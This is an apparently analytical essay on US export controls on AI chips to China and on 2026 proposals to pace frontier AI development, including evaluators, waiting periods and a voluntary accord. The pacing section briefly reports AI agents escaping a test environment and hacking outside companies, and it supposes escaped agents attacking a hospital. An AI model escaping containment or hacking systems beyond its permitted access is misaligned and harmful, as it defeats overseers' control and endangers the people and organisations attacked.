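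In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power over foreigners' use of controlled chips through the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The November rule partly addresses the same use by controlling the chips that go into a data centre. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, traces the January rule's protection of American buyers to bipartisan efforts in Congress, including the proposed GAIN AI Act and AI OVERWATCH Act.

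### How much compute could China have bought?

The largest possible effect of the January rule depends on how many H200s American customers had bought. CNAS started from an estimate that Nvidia had sold 2 million and assumed that 85 percent went to users in the United States. The 50 percent cap then gives

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000 chips.

AMD had sold enough MI325Xs to equal another 97,000 H200s. The same calculation raises the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents.

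CNAS compared this with the chips that China might make in 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, expected 300,000 of Huawei's 910C. Bloomberg expected 600,000, plus 100,000 of a newer model, the 910D. The H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than the 910C, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, so SemiAnalysis' forecast is equivalent to about 227,000 H200s. If a 910D is equivalent to one H200, as CNAS assumed, Bloomberg's forecast is equivalent to about 555,000. The two forecasts average roughly 390,000 H200s, so buying up to the cap would have given China about 2.3 times as much new compute as its own factories would.

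Other estimates are similar or higher. For Chinese production, the table uses CNAS's own figures and, for the other three estimates, the amounts implied by their comparisons.

| Estimate | Most chips allowed | Chinese production in 2026 | Imports relative to production |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 890,000 | 390,000 | 2.3 times |
| McGuire | 1 million | 400,000 | 2.5 times |
| IAPS | 890,000 | Under 360,000 | Over 2.5 times |
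| IFP | 1 million | 250,000 | About 4 times |

The third estimate comes from *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). All four estimates count processing power, which understates the H200's advantage in running finished models because the chip also has better memory. The cap could also have been higher in practice. CNAS calculated that China could obtain the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if the government approved every type of chip eligible under the rule.

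These figures compare imports with one year of Chinese production, not with all the compute available to Chinese developers, which also includes older Nvidia chips, smuggled chips and computing time rented abroad. They therefore don't show that the sales could have more than tripled China's compute.

Actual sales were also far below the cap. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s, which is 9 percent of CNAS's cap and about a fifth of its estimate for Chinese production in 2026.

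### Two theories of winning

Nvidia and David Sacks think the United States wins if the world builds AI on American technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. On this view, Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing software for them, leaving Huawei with fewer customers, less money for research and fewer programmers finding faults in its products. The United States also keeps its best chips for itself. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended an earlier policy by saying China would get only Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, according to AI Frontiers.

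Anthropic and McGuire think that the United States wins by keeping its lead in AI itself and that chips are China's main weakness. Rush Doshi, a former National Security Council official quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, warned that the H200 decision was "possibly decisive in the AI race" because China is already strong in engineering and electricity generation. More chips would let Chinese developers run more experiments, train larger models and serve more customers. It is uncertain how much this would narrow the US lead, since Moonshot AI nearly matched a US model with far less compute.

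Selling American chips to China slows Chinese chipmaking only if Chinese companies buy them instead of Huawei's. In 2026 many would probably have bought both. SemiAnalysis thought a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, limited Huawei's output. If so, Huawei could sell everything it made whether or not Nvidia sold chips in China. Over time, competition from Nvidia could still discourage investment in new Chinese factories.

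Huawei seems unlikely to replace Nvidia worldwide soon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* generously assumes that Huawei will produce 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but estimates that their combined computing power would still be only about 4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. McGuire adds that H200 sales to China could even help Huawei abroad, because China would need fewer Huawei chips at home, leaving more for export.

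Beijing's behaviour also counts against the theory that sales keep China dependent. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted by Technopolis News, thinks the Chinese government would rather create demand for its own chips than rely on better ones from Nvidia. Supporters of sales can answer that US controls caused this attitude, and Howell and Graylin both think the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking. Even if that is true, removing the controls may not reverse the effect, because Chinese leaders have learned that Washington can cut off the supply. Washington banned the H20 and then allowed it again within a few months.

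CNAS and Howell also disagree about whether exports to China leave fewer chips for Americans. CNAS points out that the H200 uses the same TSMC manufacturing process as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and that TSMC's chief executive described its advanced capacity as about three times short of demand. Howell replies that the H200 does not compete with Vera Rubin, Blackwell's successor, because Vera Rubin uses a different process, packaging and memory. Both can be right, since exports would have been more likely to displace American orders early in 2026, when Blackwell was Nvidia's main product, than after Vera Rubin began shipping.

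The number of chips sold matters as much as the decision to sell them. CNAS expects the US lead in compute to widen if exports stay fixed while American compute keeps tripling every year. But if the government applied the same 50 percent formula to Blackwell chips in 2027, McGuire estimates that China could buy 2.5 million GB300s. That would increase the compute China installs that year by more than 1,000 percent over what it could install with Chinese chips alone.

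### Who profits from each policy

Direct sales to China have recently been a small part of Nvidia's business. The $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of its revenue for the quarter. The company has more to lose from the new rule on data centres abroad. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News. That is 10 to 14 percent of annual data-centre revenue at the latest quarter's rate. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, expects demand for newer chips to make up for the loss. A company loses little from a ban while it can sell everything it makes, but it loses more if supply catches up with demand.

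US AI developers gain when their Chinese rivals lack chips. IAPS estimates that 100,000 H200s would let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reported having. A shortage of compute limits how many customers Chinese developers can win with their low prices. If exports take supply from American buyers, a ban also helps companies such as Anthropic that need enormous amounts of compute.

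Anthropic's refusal to serve customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party is some evidence that it believes what it says about China. However, a ban on chip sales to China would benefit Anthropic commercially even if the danger from China were much smaller.

The government also has a financial interest, since its 25 percent share of $2.4 billion is $600 million. That is trivial compared with the federal budget, so revenue alone is a poor explanation for a decision that could greatly affect security.

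### What the government wanted

The administration presented the sales as good for national security. Kessler said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule cites the need to preserve American technological superiority, and its limits on volume and performance are meant to do so. Trump's reasons were more commercial: he said the policy would support jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

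Trade bargaining is another possible explanation. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* says that governments used to change export controls in response to threats or new technology, never to gain leverage in negotiations. The Trump administration has departed from this practice. MLex's *US delays new export control restrictions after China deal* reports that, after the deal, the administration delayed its Affiliates Rule until November 2026. The rule would have extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own. Trump approved H200 sales less than six weeks after meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea.

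The timing doesn't prove that the H200 approval was part of a bargain. If it was a concession, China made surprisingly little use of it. CNAS suggests that Beijing's vague restrictions may also have been a bargaining tactic, since they preserved its leverage before a summit planned for April 2026 and protected demand for Huawei's chips. The H200 approval could also have been a favour to Nvidia, which had lobbied for it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, which shows that he wanted the sales but not why.

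The sales are hard to reconcile with the claim that even a short safety review would endanger the US lead. Scott Alexander estimates that ten times as much compute is worth one to two years. If Chinese developers began 2026 with the equivalent of a million H200s (an invented figure) and got another 390,000 from Chinese factories, buying 890,000 more would increase their compute by 64 percent. By Alexander's estimate, that is worth roughly three to five months, while the voluntary review in Trump's draft order would take at most 90 days. On the same assumptions, the chips that Nvidia sold in the autumn, about 80,000, are worth only 9 to 18 days, but sales were that low largely because of Beijing.

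The two policies are easier to reconcile if the administration's main goal was to help American technology companies sell their products. Lighter regulation at home and chip sales abroad both do that, and both fit Sacks's definition of winning. A policy that put the lead in frontier models first would have accepted lower sales for Nvidia.

The November rule puts the US lead in AI ahead of Nvidia's sales. Its wording may also reflect a change in who made the decisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing the bureau to issue it. An administration whose departments disagree may have no single ranking of profit and rivalry, and its policy can change when a different department takes charge.

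## Proposals to slow AI development without losing the lead

Export controls protect the US lead over China by slowing Chinese developers. Supporters of pacing would slow American developers too and use part of the lead to make AI safer. In 2026 they made three main proposals: a letter from AI company employees in July, a plan by Dario Amodei in September, and his outline of a federal law in November.

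### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signers. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies, and that some were senior executives. OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the letter.

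Employees of frontier US AI companies warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted the tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary, since a government cannot enforce a limit it has no way of measuring. They did not call for a slowdown yet. Such tools might include ways to detect a large training run or to check what a company is using its newest model for.

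Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists three events that year that had made the request seem more urgent. In April, Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, the company became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its internal code. A week before the letter, OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies.

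### Amodei's September plan

By September some people at the top of the industry wanted to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher at OpenAI, wrote that no company had solved alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. He said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

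Amodei published his plan on 12 September. It has three steps, which countries and companies need not take in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei considers this the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and committed Anthropic to it immediately.
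- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledges that some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The United States would pursue cooperation with China on safety and keep its export controls.

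Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported the plan within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. Nvidia sells chips to every side of the race, so a general slowdown could reduce its sales without giving it an advantage over anyone.

### The November outline

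In June, Anthropic (2026) had already proposed that frontier developers test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency with the authority to act on them. Amodei's November outline would go further by limiting how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and has five parts, most of which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes at length:

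- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or deploying one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The law requires every frontier company to admit them.
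- **A waiting period.** For 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The government slows the growth of capabilities more generally.

Amodei suggests two ways for the government to slow AI development. It could limit the compute that companies use for AI research, or block models above certain capability thresholds until their safeguards catch up. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he prefers thresholds because they give companies a reason to build safer technology. He also suggests that Congress let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is justified.

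Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, prefers limits on compute. He supports giving the government the power to block models but expects disputes over how to use it, because the science of risk assessment is still immature. A regulator can count chips more easily than it can judge whether a model is safe enough. But a compute limit restricts a company with excellent safeguards as much as a careless one.

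The table compares the proposals. Without evaluators, a company's competitors would have little reason to believe it was waiting, though evaluators do not slow the company directly.

| Proposal | Race it would slow | Who would enforce it | How to check compliance | If China does not join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for pacing (July) | Both | Nobody yet | Building the checks is the aim | Democracies can still use the tools at home |
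| Embedded evaluators (September) | Commercial, indirectly | Each company, later governments | Evaluators report what they find | Chinese developers go uninspected |
| Coordination among democracies (September) | Commercial | Companies, with government support | Embedded evaluators | The US lead may shrink |
| Global coordination (September) | International | Each government, over its own companies | No agreed method | Export controls remain |
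| Waiting period and thresholds (November) | Commercial | A federal agency | Evaluators and official tests | The US lead may shrink |

Even evaluators inside a company would sometimes find it hard to check compliance with the waiting period. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version allows staff to use the new model for safety and security work, but not to make future models more capable. A better method for finding mistakes in a model's reasoning could serve both purposes, so an evaluator would have to judge how the researchers meant to use it.

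### How much of the lead would a wait use up?

During the wait, a company can keep doing research with its previous model. The delay therefore depends on how much the new model would have helped. If research goes k times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of T days delays the next model by

T × (1 − 1/k) days.

For example, suppose the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. In a 90-day wait, engineers using the old model do work that would have taken them 60 days with the new one, so they lose 30 days.

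The next table shows the results of this formula for waits of 60 to 90 days and possible US leads of four and nine months, assuming that the wait applies only to US companies and that Chinese developers keep their current pace.

| Speed of research with the new model | Delay | Share of a four-month lead | Share of a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 5 to 8 days | 4 to 7% | 2 to 3% |
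| 1.5 times as fast | 20 to 30 days | 16 to 25% | 7 to 11% |
| 3 times as fast | 40 to 60 days | 33 to 49% | 15 to 22% |
| Research stops during the wait | 60 to 90 days | 49 to 74% | 22 to 33% |

These delays add up because the company has to wait after every major new model. If it finished three such models a year, each making research 1.5 times as fast, 90-day waits would set it back 90 days a year. A four-month lead would last about 16 months and a nine-month lead about three years.

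The wait therefore slows research most when AI is speeding it up most, which is when Amodei thinks the danger of losing control is greatest. But someone who fears that China could gain a decisive strategic advantage will think this is the worst time to give up any of the lead. Companies already notice the speed-up. Constantin pointed out that the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for its Gemini models' gains.

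Lifland used a more detailed model to estimate how long different waits would delay two milestones. He assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in an AI model, which he called generous. His estimates are medians and are very uncertain.

| Rule | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
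| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

A five-month delay would exceed a four-month lead and use up just over half of a nine-month one. According to Parekh, Amodei himself thinks US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. On his figures, five months would be 42 to 83 percent of the lead. Congress could reduce this danger by letting the agency not only lengthen the wait but also shorten it when Chinese developers get close.

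Lifland also estimated that postponing Anthropic's next training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods in the meantime. Amodei may still be right that six weeks is "very substantial" commercially.

Anthropic has also held back some finished models. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers (programs that detect attempts to misuse a model). It also limited one model's internal use while it improved its monitoring. Pausing a release reduces sales and protects the public from misuse, but of the two measures, only limits on internal use directly slow the research that Amodei wants to pace.

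### What companies and governments have agreed

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of six companies: Google's Sundar Pichai, Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the same day he ordered federal agencies to use the term the same way.

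Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds.
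3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. None of the four layers limits how quickly a company may train its next model or how it may use AI in research, so the accord supports Amodei's embedded evaluators but not his speed limit.

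The board committee could be the most useful part. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Better monitoring would not have helped if executives could ignore the results. A committee independent of those executives might have made them act, but its members would still work for a company that wants to release its products.

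The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, but its text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility for safety.

During a Chinese state visit in September, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the hotline and the White House's encouragement of further cooperation. The hotline doesn't limit either country's AI development, but it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a Chinese company's AI agents escaped and attacked an American hospital, Beijing could use it to explain that it had not ordered the attack.

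In the Cold War, agreement on arms limits came years after agreement on better communication. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous, but they did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. A hotline is also useful only if both sides answer it, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

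No law in the United States requires AI companies to pace their development. The employees' letter is a request, and Amodei's essays are proposals. Anthropic can end its 14-day wait at any time, and no regulator can fine a company for breaking the accord. State safety laws and federal export controls are binding, but neither makes a US company wait before using a new model for research.

That could change after January 2027, when a new Congress meets. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority for a Democratic majority, and CyberScoop notes that voters' anger about AI helped define the midterm elections. However, Trump could veto a pacing law, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

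### Would the rules protect Anthropic from competitors?

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term means that a company or industry gets regulators to serve its own interests, for example through rules that its competitors cannot afford to follow. The plan could have that effect, because Anthropic already admits evaluators and has more money for compliance than most companies. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not mind the plan, but one morning's price is weak evidence about anyone's motives.

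Parts of the plan do not fit this explanation. The waiting period most disadvantages a company whose new model is far ahead, since competitors can keep improving theirs while it waits. Small companies far from the frontier would be exempt. Amodei also opposes two things that would benefit Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he does not want compliance with the new law to protect a company from being sued.

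The employees who signed the July letter have less to gain from capturing a regulator than their companies do, although many own shares. One signer, the software engineer Robert O'Callahan, wrote that he signed because he agreed with the statement and that everyone he knew who signed was sincere. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, suspects that people look for hidden motives partly because believing the warnings would be frightening. Sincere people can still support a rule with harmful side effects, so the design of the law matters more than why its supporters want it.

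David Karpf's objection, that a market leader should not choose and admit its own supervisors, applies more to the September plan than to the November one, because under the November outline the law would require evaluators and officials could block a dangerous model. Neither change settles who would pay the evaluators or whether they could risk upsetting the company. Anthropic's evaluators include METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Since December 2025, Accenture has also been Anthropic's partner in bringing Claude to large businesses, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates. A public agency that chose the evaluators and paid them from a fee on all frontier companies would avoid this conflict.

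Antitrust law is another problem for voluntary pacing, because a court might treat an agreement to delay new models as an illegal restriction of output. The White House's approval might not protect the companies. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had worked together to raise petrol prices, and said that tacit approval by government employees would not have given them immunity. A law that imposed the same delay on every company would avoid the problem, because each would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its competitors.

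### Would pacing be a gift to China?

Critics such as Leavy think slowing American companies would give China an advantage. How much of an advantage depends on the rule and the size of the American lead. A single 90-day wait with a modest speed-up would shorten that lead by a few weeks, but repeated waits could erase a four-month lead in less than a year and a half.

According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He wants Congress to pass three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment: the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. If these measures slow China by as much as the waiting period slows the United States, the lead stays the same and both countries reach dangerous capabilities later. If chips or equipment get past the controls, or Chinese developers learn to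 work with fewer chips, the United States loses part of its lead by waiting.

China calls pacing a "Cold War tactic". Amodei's proposal gives Chinese officials some reason to think so, because he asks China to cooperate on safety while trying to keep advanced chips from it, and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. For Beijing, joining on those terms could mean agreeing to stay behind.

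China could still benefit from cooperating. If an AI system escaped control and spread across the internet, it would put Chinese hospitals and banks at risk along with American ones, whichever country had built it. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while restricting trade and supporting opposite sides in wars. But they were roughly equal in nuclear weapons by then, and each had to give something up. If China is behind in AI, its government may want more chips in return for accepting a limit. The export controls that make it safer for the United States to slow down alone could therefore make it harder to persuade China to slow down too.

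### Is pacing too weak?

Some safety advocates think Amodei's plan is far too timid. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog, when the driver needs to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough for AI to escape human control. Six waits would then delay this by only 84 days, even if no progress happened during them.

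On the same assumptions, the 60-to-90-day wait would gain about 12 to 18 months. Lifland's estimates are much lower, partly because he accounts for research continuing during the wait. Häggström, though, mainly objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless his competitors do. He thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

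This view is known as SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have defended it against criticism from Scott Alexander. Supporters argue that stopping alone would show the public and other governments that the danger was serious, while critics worry that customers, staff and investors could move to companies that care less about safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that expects its rival to race earns more by racing than by slowing down alone, which partly supports the critics' worry. But the firms in the model care only about profit, and someone who thinks the next AI systems could kill everyone would not decide on profit alone.

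Amodei rejects a full stop as both "infeasible and undesirable". He cites the danger from authoritarian states, AI's benefits, and his belief that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

The main disagreement is over how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making superintelligence reliably safe would take many years of slower development. Even Amodei's figure is a problem for a plan that relies on US companies alone, because he puts the lead over China at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. To gain two extra years without falling behind, the United States would have to extend its lead or persuade China to slow down too. Lifland objects that the November essay says little about international coordination, which was one of the three steps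 in September.

Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, and look for ways to slow China down. Amodei agrees that the United States should not let China win a race to superintelligence, but he would slow development rather than pause it, and negotiate along the way.
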